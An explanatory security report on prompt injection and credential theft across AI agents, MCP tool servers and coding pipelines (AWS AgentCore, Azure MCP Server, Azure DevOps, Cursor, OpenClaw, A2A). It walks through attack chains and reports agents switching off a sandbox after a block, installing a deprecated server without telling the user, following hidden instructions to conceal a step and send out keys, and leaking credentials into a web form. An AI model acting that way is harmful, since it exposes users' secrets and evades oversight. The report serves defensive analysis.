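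For a new agent, the change prevents a tool that can only fetch web addresses from obtaining credentials. BeyondTrust tested the protection with AgentCore's Browser. A web page cannot open a session with the metadata service, because browsers refuse to send that kind of request to another address unless the address has agreed to accept it. That rule doesn't apply to a program that controls the browser from outside. BeyondTrust's program intercepted the browser's plain requests, rewrote them into the required form and read the credentials off the page. Anyone who controls the browser's automation can therefore get the credentials, though a malicious page alone should not be enough.

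AWS took longer to correct the permissions. Cornelißen, citing Zenity, reports that AWS trimmed the default role between June and the end of September 2026. Unit 42 had reported a very similar problem in the toolkit's role in November 2025, roughly seven to ten months earlier. AWS still does not regard Zenity's findings as a vulnerability. A new default may not change the roles already in customers' accounts, since customers often extend such roles and AWS can't safely rewrite them.

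### Attacks that skip the model

In a later report, BeyondTrust showed that a caller with one cloud permission could get the role credentials of an existing AgentCore agent without sending the model anything. The permission lets the caller run shell commands with full administrator rights in the agent's virtual machine, alongside the agent's own process. A shell command can then fetch the credentials from the metadata service. Using version 2 of the metadata service doesn't prevent this. Instructions to the model and filters on its output don't either, because the request never passes through the model.

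The caller needs to know the agent's identifier, and the agent must accept AWS permissions as proof of identity. Agents that require a signed web token reject the call. A caller who is also allowed to create AgentCore resources and assign roles to them can set up a new agent with any eligible role and read that role's credentials.

AWS recommends withholding the command permission from anyone who doesn't need it. Yet AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes it, as does any policy that allows all AgentCore actions. An administrator who uses one of these policies to let a colleague manage agents may unintentionally let the colleague act as any of them. An injected agent could do the same if its role included the permission, although BeyondTrust did not test that.

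Three flaws in AWS's software gave attackers other ways in. Two security researchers presented the first, a flaw in the managed Harness, at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. BeyondTrust described the other two on 28 September. Both are in AgentCore's Python development kit, in a function that installs software packages in the Code Interpreter.

| Flaw | What the attacker supplies | Affected | AWS's fix |
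|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-18830 | A forged tool call in a request to the Harness | The managed service before 31 July 2026 | A check on AWS's servers, with no action needed from customers |
| CVE-2026-12530 | A package name that contains a command | Kit versions 1.1.3 to 1.6.0 | A stricter rule for names, in version 1.6.1 |
| CVE-2026-16796 | A command hidden in the part of a name that selects optional extras | All kit versions before 1.18.1 | Version 1.18.1 |

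The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) explains that the Harness flaw let an authenticated caller run an agent's tools without the model choosing them. The caller could write a tool call into the last message of a request, and the Harness would execute it as if the model had produced it. An attacker could therefore misuse the agent's access in place without persuading the model, but could do only what the agent's tools already allowed. AWS's fix covers its managed service. The open-source Strands code, which the researchers say the Harness is built on, still contained a similar shortcut on 5 August. The shortcut is dangerous only in applications that let strangers submit structured messages or alter the stored conversation.

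The package flaws are closer to prompt injection. The function put the package name into an installation command, so a crafted name could add another command. AWS first blocked an incomplete list of dangerous characters. It then introduced a stricter rule but overlooked the syntax for optional extras, so BeyondTrust bypassed that rule too. The added command could read the interpreter's credentials.

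Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* lists three conditions for that result: attacker-influenced input reaches the function, the kit is a vulnerable version, and the interpreter has a role. The input could come from a user, from a file of required packages in an untrusted code repository, or from other content that an agent processes. In the last two cases, the model would only have to install a package listed in the project's own files, which coding agents routinely do. Because that instruction doesn't look harmful, training a model to refuse suspicious instructions would help little. AWS's advice reflects this, since besides upgrading, it tells customers not to pass untrusted or model-generated package names to the function.

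According to BeyondTrust, the isolation between virtual machines held throughout. The attacker's code stayed inside the sandbox, but the sandbox also contained the role's credentials.

### Google's Vertex AI

Provider-set identities have caused similar problems on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models and agents. In *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, Unit 42 showed that a user with permission to run custom training jobs could act under the platform's own service identity, which could read far more of the project's data than the user could. Google fixed the problem. The attack involved no agent or planted text, so it is relevant here mainly as an early case of the same design.

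In January 2026 the security company XM Cyber described how users with few permissions could take over the service identities that Google attaches to Vertex AI workloads. Google replied that the services were working as intended. Two months later, Unit 42 reported in *Double Agents* that it had deployed an agent whose code requested the default identity's credentials from the metadata service. The credentials gave read access to the storage in the customer's project. Google revised its documentation and advised customers to assign an identity of their own with narrower permissions. Both attacks require an attacker who can already change or deploy code in the project, so they are closer to BeyondTrust's permission path than to Zenity's chat message.

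Google's agent development kit also had a flaw similar to the Harness flaw. The Hacker News reports that an attacker who controlled events in the stored session, or who submitted function calls as a user, could make the kit execute tool calls that no model had made. Google addressed this in version 2.5.0.

### What a test in one's own account can prove

The researchers ran these attacks against accounts and agents they had set up themselves. A single success is strong evidence for the part of an attack chain that depends on permissions, because AWS applies the same rules in every account. If the toolkit's role can download another agent's image in Unit 42's account, it can do so in any account where the role is unchanged.

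Whoever builds a test agent chooses its model, instructions and tools, and can rewrite the message until it works. A published success therefore proves that some message worked on some agent, but doesn't show how likely a planted sentence is to work on a company's own agent. Most of the AgentCore findings don't test whether a model would follow planted text, because the researcher starts with running code, a compromised agent or a cloud permission. Zenity's attack starts with a chat message and BeyondTrust's with a CSV file, but neither provides a measured success rate.

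By testing in their own accounts, researchers can determine whether the steps after the model's, such as the last two in the ticket agent's chain, work in a particular configuration. For AWS's customers as a whole, the relevant number is the share of production agents whose role is as broad as the default. AWS could count these agents, but the researchers could not see into other customers' accounts.

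The tests also don't show whether criminals used these routes before AWS closed them. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that they didn't, because AWS does not log many of the relevant calls unless the customer turns logging on, and calls made with a stolen role appear under the agent's name.

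## Case reports: tool servers that act with cloud or developer authority

In the AgentCore attacks, the credentials were on the machine where an agent or its code ran. An agent that works through an MCP server may hold no cloud credentials, because the server holds them and makes the calls. The server is therefore a second source of authority for an attacker, and it often has more authority than the agent's current task needs because its identity must cover every tool that anyone might use.

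Microsoft's Azure MCP Server lets agents manage an Azure account, for example by listing storage accounts, searching logs or deploying a virtual machine. By April 2026 it had 276 tools for 57 Azure services, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Azure MCP Server 2.0 Stable Release for Self-Hosted Agentic Cloud Automation* (2026).

The server can run on a developer's computer or on a remote machine, where it serves many people's agents. Token Security's *MCPwned* (2026), by Ariel Simon, describes a remote server that signed in to Azure with credentials configured on the server, no matter who was calling. If that identity can create virtual machines because an administrator needs to, the agent of an engineer who only reads logs can create them too. Simon thinks such an identity is "probably over-privileged". That is a reasonable guess, but he has no measurements from real companies, and his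 employer sells software for managing machine identities.

Callers can only make requests that some tool offers, but this limit is in the server's code, not in the identity's permissions. Microsoft's *CHANGELOG* (2025) records that the company removed the two tools that fetched secrets and keys from Azure's vaults in July 2025. Removing them did not change what the identity itself could read. Archestra's *Azure MCP Server* reproduces documentation from late August 2025 or later that still lists a tool that could run any command of Azure's command-line program, presumably including the one that reads a secret. An attacker who gets the identity's token out of the server can bypass the tools.

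### A token sent to the attacker's address

On 10 March 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-26118, that let attackers obtain this token. Microsoft rated its severity at 8.8 out of 10. MITRE's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), classifies it as SSRF by an authorised attacker.

Microsoft's advisory *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack on tools that take the identifier of an Azure resource, such as a storage account, as a parameter. An attacker could instead supply a web address they controlled. The MCP server would send its request there, possibly with its managed identity token attached, since a real Azure service would have required one. The attacker could then read any token included in the request.

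The attacker changed where Azure MCP Server sent a token it had already obtained properly, whereas in the earlier link-preview example the attacker made a server fetch credentials. The session and header that metadata services require don't prevent this attack, because the server can supply them when it requests the token normally.

According to Microsoft, the attacker gained the permissions of the server's managed identity but no wider administrator rights. A single token probably gave less access than that, because its audience should limit it to one service. An attacker who could use tools for several services might have collected a token for each.

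Microsoft's advisory describes an attacker who can interact with the agent, and its severity score is based on an attacker who has some access and needs no help from another user. The advisory doesn't mention planted text, but indirect prompt injection could plausibly have triggered the flaw too. For example, a ticket could ask an agent to check a storage account and give the attacker's address as the account's identifier. The model would only have to copy that address into a tool call, which looks as harmless as installing a listed package did in the AgentCore case.

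Microsoft knew of no attacks that used the flaw when it published the advisory, and considered exploitation less likely. It fixed the flaw in versions 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17, which customers had to install themselves. The stable version 2.0, released in April, also validates endpoints, the addresses that the server contacts, more strictly. If a server checks an address before attaching a token, the attack fails even when the model has accepted the attacker's address.

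### MCPwned

Simon tried a different way to get the server's credentials, which was to run his own code on a remote Azure MCP Server. He started with the tool that passed commands to Azure's command-line program. Adding a second command did not work, because the server treated everything he sent as input to that program.

However, one of the program's ordinary functions downloads a file from cloud storage and saves it wherever the server's user account can write. Simon put a script in a storage account he controlled and had the tool save it over a file that the machine runs automatically, such as a start-up script. His code then ran on the server and could read its Azure credentials from environment variables.

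He first did this by asking a model, in one plain sentence, to download the file. This worked, but it was slow, and the model sometimes did something else when given the same prompt. He therefore recorded the model's request to the server and wrote a program that sent the same request directly, so the final attack does not involve a model. The server required no login, so the program needed only a network connection to it.

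Many companies would keep a server like this on an internal network, where an outside attacker can't reach it but an employee's agent can. Text planted in a ticket might get the agent to make the tool call for the attacker. Simon did not test this attack. He does warn that whoever controls the server can send false data, possibly including instructions, to every other agent that uses it.

According to Simon, Microsoft responded to his report by removing both the type of network connection he had used and the command-running tool. It later released a version that requires callers to log in and calls Azure with the calling user's permissions, which is called on-behalf-of access. An engineer who may only read logs can then no longer create machines through the server. Version 2.0 supports on-behalf-of access, but companies that run the server alongside Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building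 AI applications, can use a managed identity instead. In that case, what the server can do again depends on how narrow an administrator made that identity's role.

### Whether MCPwned is CVE-2026-26118

*Azure MCP Server*, a page about the vulnerability by the vendor PolicyLayer, treats MCPwned and CVE-2026-26118 as one flaw. They are easy to confuse because Microsoft and Token Security published only 16 days apart and both described the loss of the server's identity, but their accounts differ on almost everything else.

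| | CVE-2026-26118 | MCPwned |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The server sends a request, with its token, to an address the attacker chose | A tool writes the attacker's file to the server, which then runs it |
| Attacker | Has authorised access | Has no login, only a network connection |
| Finder | Daniel Santos of Microsoft | Ariel Simon of Token Security |
| Versions | 1.0.0 up to 1.0.2, and the 2.0.0 test versions before beta.17 | Versions with the older network connection, removed in 0.4.0 |

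The version numbers are the strongest evidence that Simon's article and CVE-2026-26118 describe different flaws. On 15 July 2025, in version 0.4.0, Microsoft removed the connection that Simon used. CVE-2026-26118 affects no version before 1.0.0, which Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October. Simon's article also gives no CVE number.

Simon says that Microsoft removed the connection after his report, but the sample storage link in his article was created on 11 August 2025, nearly four weeks after the removal. He may have repeated the attack on an older version for the article. The two flaws are almost certainly separate, because even the August date is before the release of 1.0.0.

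A company still running version 0.3 of the server is exposed to MCPwned, but that version is not among those listed for CVE-2026-26118. A scanner that checks only for the listed versions would therefore not flag the server.

### A hosted service without a login, and a tool that fetched anything

A third flaw, CVE-2026-32211, resembles MCPwned more closely. Microsoft published it on 2 April 2026 with a severity of 9.1. MITRE's *Azure MCP Server Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes a missing login check that let an attacker without an account obtain information over the network. But MITRE lists the affected product as Azure Web Apps and the flaw as one in a Microsoft-hosted service, whereas Simon attacked software that customers can run themselves. The entry doesn't identify the exposed information, so it is unclear whether it included tokens. According to PolicyLayer's *Azure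 MCP Server Missing Authentication*, Microsoft fixed the problem on its side and customers did not have to do anything.

BlueRock Security found another weakness in the MCP server for MarkItDown, Microsoft's tool for converting documents into text for models. According to PolicyLayer's summary of the January 2026 disclosure, the tool would fetch any address, including a cloud metadata service's. If that service answers plain requests, as the first version of AWS's does, the tool could return the machine's credentials as document text.

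An attack on MarkItDown could plausibly use planted text, because the tool normally follows links to documents. But as with the AgentCore chat attack, an outside attacker would also have to get the agent to send the credentials out.

### A hidden comment in Azure DevOps

On-behalf-of access is a good alternative to a shared identity because it limits each caller to their own permissions. But it doesn't help when the caller's agent follows someone else's instructions. Manifold Security, which sells runtime protection for AI agents, demonstrated this in July 2026 with another Microsoft tool server.

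Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for software teams. It stores code, runs build pipelines, and holds wikis and work items such as bug reports. Its MCP server lets an agent use all of these with the permissions of the developer running it. The version that Manifold tested runs locally and uses a personal access token, a stored key that the developer creates. The Hacker News describes Manifold's attack:

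1. A contributor to one project opens a pull request that looks normal. Its description contains instructions inside an HTML comment, a kind of note that a web page's source can contain but a browser does not display.
2. A reviewer reads the description in the browser, sees nothing unusual, and asks an agent to review the change.
3. The agent requests the pull request through the MCP server. Azure DevOps returns the description exactly as the contributor wrote it, and the server passes it to the model with the hidden comment included.
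4. The agent follows the comment. It starts a pipeline in a different project, then reads a confidential wiki page that the contributor has no permission to open.
5. It posts the contents of the page as a comment on the pull request, where the contributor can read them.

This is misuse in place, because the attacker never received the reviewer's token and the reviewer had permission for every call. The pull request carried the injected instructions to the agent and the stolen page back out, so the attacker needed no server to receive the page. A filter on the agent's internet connections would have registered only traffic to Azure DevOps.

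Manifold's test extracted one wiki page, but the company says the same access extends to source code, secrets and work items. The ability to start a pipeline may be more serious. Pipelines often have their own credentials, so starting one can give an attacker a path to systems that the reviewer can't access directly, as the build pipeline did to storage in the ticket-agent example. Manifold started a pipeline but did not demonstrate such a path.

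### What the attack requires

The attack works only if the attacker can write the text of a pull request, someone gives that text to an agent, the reviewer has wider access than the attacker, and the agent can run tools without asking for approval.

An attacker needs write access to only one project to supply the text of a pull request, as eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* also reports. This excludes strangers, who could submit the support tickets in earlier examples, but not a contractor, a junior employee or someone who has stolen either one's account. Manifold considers it normal for the reviewer to have wider access, because reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they check. This is plausible for most companies, although Manifold does not base it on a survey.

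Automatic approval is the easiest precondition for a company to change. Manifold ran its test without approval prompts, which would have given the human reviewer a chance to notice that an agent reviewing one project was trying to start a pipeline in another. Prompts only help if someone reads them, and Manifold expects more teams to run reviews automatically whenever a pull request arrives. Nobody would be there to approve the calls, and a leak could continue for longer before anyone noticed.

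Manifold reproduced the attack with GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. The two agents come from different companies, so the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one harness. The published account doesn't give the number of attempts.

### The tool without the safeguard

Microsoft had already added spotlighting to the server as a defence against this kind of attack. Spotlighting marks untrusted content so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Manifold read the server's source code and found that the tools for wiki pages and build logs applied the marking, but the tool that returns a pull request did not.

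The attacker's text reached the model without being marked as untrusted. The safeguard applied instead to the confidential wiki page, which the attacker had not written, because the tool that returned the page marks its output as untrusted.

The cause was probably an oversight. Each tool has to pass its output through a shared function that adds the marking, but a tool still works normally if its developer forgets this step, and users can't easily notice the omission. Marking every tool's output by default would be safer, since a developer would then have to deliberately exempt a tool.

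It is uncertain how much the missing marking contributed. Manifold did not report testing the attack on a version of the tool with the marking, and a model can follow an instruction despite it. Adding the marking to the pull request tool would probably make the attack less reliable, but it would not change the reviewer's permissions or the available tools.

### Microsoft's reply and the state of the fix

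Microsoft thanked Manifold and called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk". The risk was indeed known. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs had used an issue in a public GitHub repository to make an agent read a private repository and leak its contents through a pull request. But Microsoft's knowledge of the risk also makes the gap in its own safeguard harder to excuse.

Microsoft also pointed out that the attacker needs write access and that a second user must run an AI tool on the content. It advised customers to limit access to projects and to review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them. Limiting access would help, but reviewing the change would not have in Manifold's test, because the web page reviewers use doesn't show the comment. A program that searches the original text of descriptions for hidden comments would find it.

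The Hacker News checked the source code on 21 July 2026 and found the pull request tool still unprotected. The latest release at that time was version 2.8.0, from 24 June. Microsoft had not said whether it would change the code, and the flaw had no CVE number.

In August, Microsoft made a hosted version of the server generally available and reorganised the local server's tools to match it (InfoQ, 2026). It is unclear whether this reorganisation also protected the pull request tool. Manifold had tested only the local server but argued that the hosted one would have the same weakness, because the cause was in the server's code, not in how agents connect to it. The hosted server initially worked only with certain Microsoft clients, including Copilot CLI, so teams using other agents still had to use the local server.

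By 21 July nobody had publicly reported the Azure DevOps attack outside Manifold's tests, but in June Microsoft (2026) described an attempt to use the same hiding method on GitHub. An unknown person had placed instructions in an HTML comment in an issue, where an automated agent would read them. The repository was a copy of a large open-source documentation project, and Microsoft believes the person was using it to find out which instructions worked.

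### Stolen tokens and deceived models

The five cases differ in whether a credential moved and whether the attack depended on a model following someone else's instructions.

| Case | Did a credential leave the server? | Did a model have to be deceived? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-26118 | Yes, possibly the managed identity's token | No, if the attacker could use the agent directly |
| MCPwned | Yes, the server's Azure credentials | No, a program could call the server |
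| CVE-2026-32211 | Unknown | No |
| MarkItDown | Possible on some cloud machines | No, if the attacker could call the tool |
| Azure DevOps | No | Yes |

Only the Azure DevOps attack demonstrated indirect prompt injection. The other four cases were conventional software flaws, such as a missing login or an unchecked address, in programs that serve agents. These flaws would have been serious without any model, but planted text could probably have triggered some of them, allowing attackers to reach a server through the model that they could not contact themselves.

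Conventional flaws are also easier to fix. Making a server check where it sends its token closes CVE-2026-26118 for every model and every wording of the attack. Microsoft can't close the Azure DevOps route as completely by repairing one function, because a developer may legitimately ask an agent to read a pull request, open a wiki page or post a comment. Removing the pipeline and wiki tools from an agent that only reviews code would block Manifold's sequence, and the local server has a setting that loads only selected groups of tools.

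CVE numbers are a poor guide to the risk from planted text. CVE-2026-26118 and CVE-2026-32211 have high severity scores, but attackers can exploit both without deceiving a model. The Azure DevOps attack does require deceiving a model, and it had no CVE number when The Hacker News checked. A company that monitors its tool servers only through vulnerability databases could install every listed update and still run a server that passes hidden instructions to its reviewers' agents.

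## Case reports: coding agents, build pipelines and agents that instruct other agents

Coding agents need wide access for ordinary work such as reading a repository, running its tests, installing packages and calling cloud services. As a result, an agent that reads a stranger's pull request often runs in the same environment as credentials for production systems. In the Azure DevOps attack, the pull request was also where the attacker could read the stolen page.

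The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to read private data, process untrusted content and communicate with the outside. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* discusses it alongside the Agents Rule of Two, a rule of thumb that an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself.

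An agent that reviews public pull requests in a build pipeline breaks this rule almost by design. Its input comes from anyone who can open a pull request. The pipeline starts a temporary machine for each job and typically gives it secrets, such as a key for the model provider and a token for the repository, which any program in the job may be able to read. The agent posts its review where the author of the pull request will see it. A team can split the work so that one job reads the text without any secrets and another posts the result, but this helps only if the job with the secrets treats the first job's output as untrusted.

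### Developers' machines

A developer's laptop usually receives less text from strangers than a public pipeline does, but it often holds more credentials. Cloud command-line tools save login credentials in files in the developer's home folder. An agent with terminal access runs under the developer's user account, so it can read those files without querying a metadata service.

Forever Security found another way to reach such files, through the browsers built into coding assistants. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a project disguised as a financial report. The developer asks the assistant to set up the project, the assistant offers a link to a page in it, and the developer clicks the link. In OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, that page could read the rest of the disk. VS Code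 and Claude Desktop restricted the page to its own folder, but they didn't restrict the background scripts it launched. Forever's test page collected login keys and package-publishing tokens and sent them out. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer had agreed to trust the project folder. However, Anthropic accepted a report from another company, Noma Security, a day after Forever's. Forever's Gal Weizman objects that everyone clicks "Trust" because the assistant is unusable otherwise. His objection is reasonable, and the trust prompt also appears when the developer has had little chance to inspect the project.

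The model only offers a link in that attack. It plays a larger part in Forever's test of the coding tool Cursor, where a web page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button. The developer approved the command with one keypress, and Cursor's sandbox blocked it. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. A sandbox gives little protection against an injected agent that can switch it off. The attack doesn't work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October.

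Agents can also widen their own access by installing tools. Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an MCP server that its owner no longer maintained. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from the model's training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how often agents install or suggest such servers, since Glow selected only sessions where they had done so. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

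One of these abandoned servers lets an agent operate a browser. Because of a flaw in the server, planted text can make the agent start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The developer has approved web browsing, and the harness applies that approval to whatever the browsing tool does. Glow had seen no attacks that used the flaw, but the server's maintainers don't intend to fix it.

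### Three vendors' own pipelines

Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds agents for automated penetration testing, looked for similar gaps in build pipelines. In July 2026 he reported tests on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Action, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. He ran the tests against the vendors' own repositories, in configurations that the vendors ship or recommend. This is stronger evidence than a test on an agent the researcher built, because a customer's careless configuration can't explain the results.

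Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes a pull request that arrives with a tidy bug report in its description. The agent reads the report, extracts shell commands from it and gets them approved. It then posts their output on the pull request, and the maintainer may not see any of this until the next morning.

Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets this way. Meged reported several findings, and Anthropic patched each in turn. In his last round, he recovered secrets through a channel that had survived every earlier fix. It didn't connect to an attacker's server, write files or create log entries. A company that watched only for unusual network traffic would have missed it.

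Gemini CLI's harness accepted the operator's restriction but did not enforce it when executing the command. Meged used the configuration that Google's documentation recommends for pipelines that process untrusted input. Google published the finding as part of an advisory with a severity of 10.0 out of 10, though that score may also reflect other parts of the advisory.

Codex CLI runs commands in a sandbox that protects a list of file paths. Meged's attack used pipelines whose stages share a folder. One stage can write a file outside the protected paths, and the next stage reads it as trusted context. An attacker's text can therefore pass between stages even when the sandbox works as OpenAI designed it in each one. Help Net Security reports leaked secrets only for Anthropic's pipeline, so on the published evidence the three results are not equally serious.

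### How approved steps combine into a leak

Suppose a harness lets a code-review agent run read-only commands, because they change nothing, and post its findings on the pull request. An attacker can plant an instruction to run a command that displays the job's settings and include the output in the review. The harness allows both actions, and the settings, including any secrets they contain, appear on a public page.

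A read is safe or unsafe depending on who will see the output, but the harness checks the command before that is known. A harness that checks each step separately allows every sequence of allowed steps, including harmful ones. Adding checks won't help unless one of them can compare where data came from with where it is going.

Meged argues that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the actual vulnerabilities were in the harness. This goes slightly too far. The harness can leak the secret only after the model has followed the planted text, so a model that reliably refused would also have stopped this attack. But Meged's tests do show that a better model is not the only defense, because the vendors could have stopped the attack in ordinary code.

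He recommends that the harness check whether an earlier approval still applies before it publishes a command's output, loads a file as configuration or passes text to a tool with broader access. This check is difficult for published output. A harness can search a comment for known secrets, but an agent can encode or split a secret so that the search misses it. Keeping the secret out of the process that reads the pull request avoids the problem.

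### The argument over single fixes

Meged and the vendors also disagree about how to repair such flaws. He says that every patch changed what counted as safe, and that he could tell from the change where to look next. Anthropic paid him a bounty in each round. He thinks the payments were right, but that paying for each bypass separately lets a vendor treat a problem as closed when the underlying exposure remains. He prefers Google's approach because Google called its advisory an "Update to the Trust Model", naming the structural problem.

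A title proves little about a repair, however, and Meged doesn't claim that Anthropic's patches were careless. He says each one fixed the specific vulnerability. A vendor that knows of a working attack on its users has to block it at once rather than wait for a redesign. The criticism is fair if the vendor does nothing beyond the quick patch, and one researcher's repeated success against the same part of a product is good evidence that the vendor did nothing more.

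Google's own tool server, MCP Toolbox for Databases, had a similar sequence of flaws. Its HTTP tool lets an agent send web requests to an address that an administrator has configured and fill in part of the path. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11720* describes how an attacker could put sequences meaning "go up one folder" into the path to get outside the part of the service that the administrator had allowed. Google's release notes for 21 May 2026, in *github googleapis/mcp-toolbox v1.3.0* (2026), list a fix for path traversal in the HTTP tool. However, through version 1.4.0 the tool still followed redirects to other servers without checking the final destination.

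### The poisoned job interview

Meged tested pipelines to get them fixed. Mitiga's *The Take-Home Test* (2026) describes what it presents as a real attack on a developer's machine. Someone posing as a recruiter invited the developer to a private repository with a coding assignment. Criminals have used such assignments to deliver malware since at least 2023, but this repository contained none. It held a plausible web application, with hidden instructions in the files that coding agents automatically load for guidance on a project.

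The developer opened it in Cursor with terminal access, MCP tools and automatic execution switched on, and asked how to run the project. According to Mitiga's timeline, the agent took 1 minute and 51 seconds to do the following:

1. It read the project's guidance files and MCP settings, which contained the attacker's instructions.
2. Twenty-nine seconds after the question, it read a long-term AWS key from the developer's credentials file.
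3. It asked AWS which account and identity the key belonged to.
4. It read the developer's settings for Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines, and listed the infrastructure that the developer's tools managed.
5. It searched the project for further secrets.
6. It sent what it had collected to the attacker through an MCP tool.

The project's own settings had added that tool. Its description called it a check of the local environment and listed the contents of the credentials file as one of its required inputs. A model normally relies on such descriptions to learn how to call a tool, so the theft looked like a correct tool call. The planted instructions also told the agent not to mention the step. Security software on the laptop raised no alert because developers run the same commands every day.

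The stolen key belonged to a service account for a build pipeline. Cleaning or replacing the laptop would not have disabled it, because AWS accepts such a key until someone disables or deletes it. The attacker could also use it without further access to the developer, the agent or the repository. If the file had contained only temporary credentials, the attacker would have had to act before they expired or use them in that time to create longer-lasting access.

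Mitiga, which sells detection of this type of attack, doesn't name the victim. It describes the two minutes on the laptop much more specifically than what followed. It says the theft led to persistent access to production systems, but then lists what an attacker could do with suitable permissions, such as creating new users or altering pipelines. The agent's call to AWS proved that the key worked, but it is less clear whether the attacker went on to use it, which would complete the relay.

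Each step in the timeline is technically plausible, and none requires a software flaw. But the preconditions are more demanding than the short timeline suggests, because automatic execution had to be on and a pipeline's permanent key had to be on a personal machine. Approval prompts would have given the developer several chances to ask why a coding test needed AWS credentials. If the developer had opened the assignment on a disposable machine without credentials, the agent would have had nothing to collect.

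### Agents that give credentials away

Mitiga's attacker had to write instructions for the agent, but in one test by Okta, an agent entered its credentials into an ordinary web form without any planted instructions. The testers had OpenClaw, an open-source agent program launched in November 2025, fill in an inquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. The agent put its entire store of credentials into the email field, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token. Nobody had asked for a credential, and the agent's own instructions only mentioned that it had a tool for managing them.

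The model was dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual restrictions, so the result is weak evidence of how leading models fill in forms. It does show that an agent can leak credentials without being attacked, and that the owner of a website with a form could collect them by accident.

Okta got a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to leak a token in a longer test. The testers assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's account on the chat service Telegram, through which the user controlled the agent. Their steps were:

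1. They asked the agent to fetch a login token but not to show it in the chat, since that would be insecure. The agent agreed and displayed it in a terminal window on the user's computer.
2. They reset the agent, which lost the earlier conversation and with it any record that the token was on the screen.
3. They asked for a screenshot of the desktop and had the agent post it in the chat.

This is direct control of an agent rather than indirect prompt injection, because the attacker writes as the user. An outsider who could only plant text in a ticket would find it much harder to reset the agent between steps. Still, the leak has the same structure as the one in Meged's pipelines. Displaying a token on its owner's screen can be reasonable, and so can sharing a screenshot with the owner, but the agent had no memory connecting the two steps.

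In another test, the agent supplied a refresh token for a Gmail account when asked, then warned that showing it in the chat was a risk and that the user should revoke it. A refresh token lets its holder obtain new access tokens, so it can be more useful than a single short-lived access token. The warning was correct but did not protect the token, because anyone watching the chat already had it.

Okta, which sells identity management, concludes that companies should manage agents as identities. The tests support a more modest claim, that a model that can recognise a risky disclosure may still make one.

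### One agent instructs another

In Meged's Codex test, one stage of a pipeline trusted a file that another stage had written. Agents can also send each other tasks directly. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google announced in April 2025, lets agents from different vendors discover each other and coordinate their work. Unit 42 explains that an agent may run in the same program as the agent that calls it or as a separate service elsewhere on the network. A company may well use A2A alongside MCP.

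Researchers questioned the trust between such agents almost immediately. In A2A, an agent describes its abilities on an Agent Card. The Hacker News' *Critical MCP and A2A Flaws* (2025) reports a demonstration by Trustwave SpiderLabs in which an attacker who already controls one agent exaggerates the abilities on its card. The host, which assigns tasks to agents, then sends its requests to the attacker's agent.

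Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, described attacks in the opposite direction, where the compromised agent sends out tasks. He calls them "protocol pivoting", a term reported in October 2026. An attacker gets in through one protocol, exploits the trust between systems where two protocols meet, and reaches functions available only through the other protocol. For example, an agent that translates documents receives a planted instruction through MCP and passes it on over A2A as an ordinary task. The receiving agent carries it out because the request came from another agent inside the network. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, adds that the receiving agent might have refused the same request if it had come directly from the attacker.

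*Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, an article on the French site Developpez, reports that six organisations acknowledged vulnerabilities over five months, though it later counts five. The six are Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. The article gives a severity score of 2.7 out of 10 for Rapid7's flaw, CVE-2026-97228, which Rapid7 fixed in September, and 8 for Google's.

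### Google's MCP Toolbox

Google's flaw, now CVE-2026-14540, was in how MCP Toolbox for Databases handles redirects. *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (MITRE, 2026) credits Mohiuddin with finding it and lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected. An attacker supplies a path that leads to a redirect on the configured service. The Toolbox follows the redirect without checking the new address and sends a request to an internal system that the attacker can't reach directly.

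IONIX's *CVE-2026-14540* lists cloud metadata services among the possible targets, though services that require a session or a special header would usually refuse a redirected request.

According to the official description, which NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) also records, "a malicious data-driven prompt" could supply the path, so planted text is a recognised way to trigger the flaw. Google scored the flaw at 8.0 on the assumption that an attack needs no action by a user. The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, later scored it at 6.1, according to exploitDog's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), on the assumption that a user must take part and that the damage is limited. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-14540 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) reproduces that assessment. The two scores come from different versions of the scoring system, so the gap between them matters less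 than the disagreement over whether a user must act. Google's assumption is right if the attacker can call the Toolbox directly, but an attacker who relies on planted text may first need someone to ask an agent to read it.

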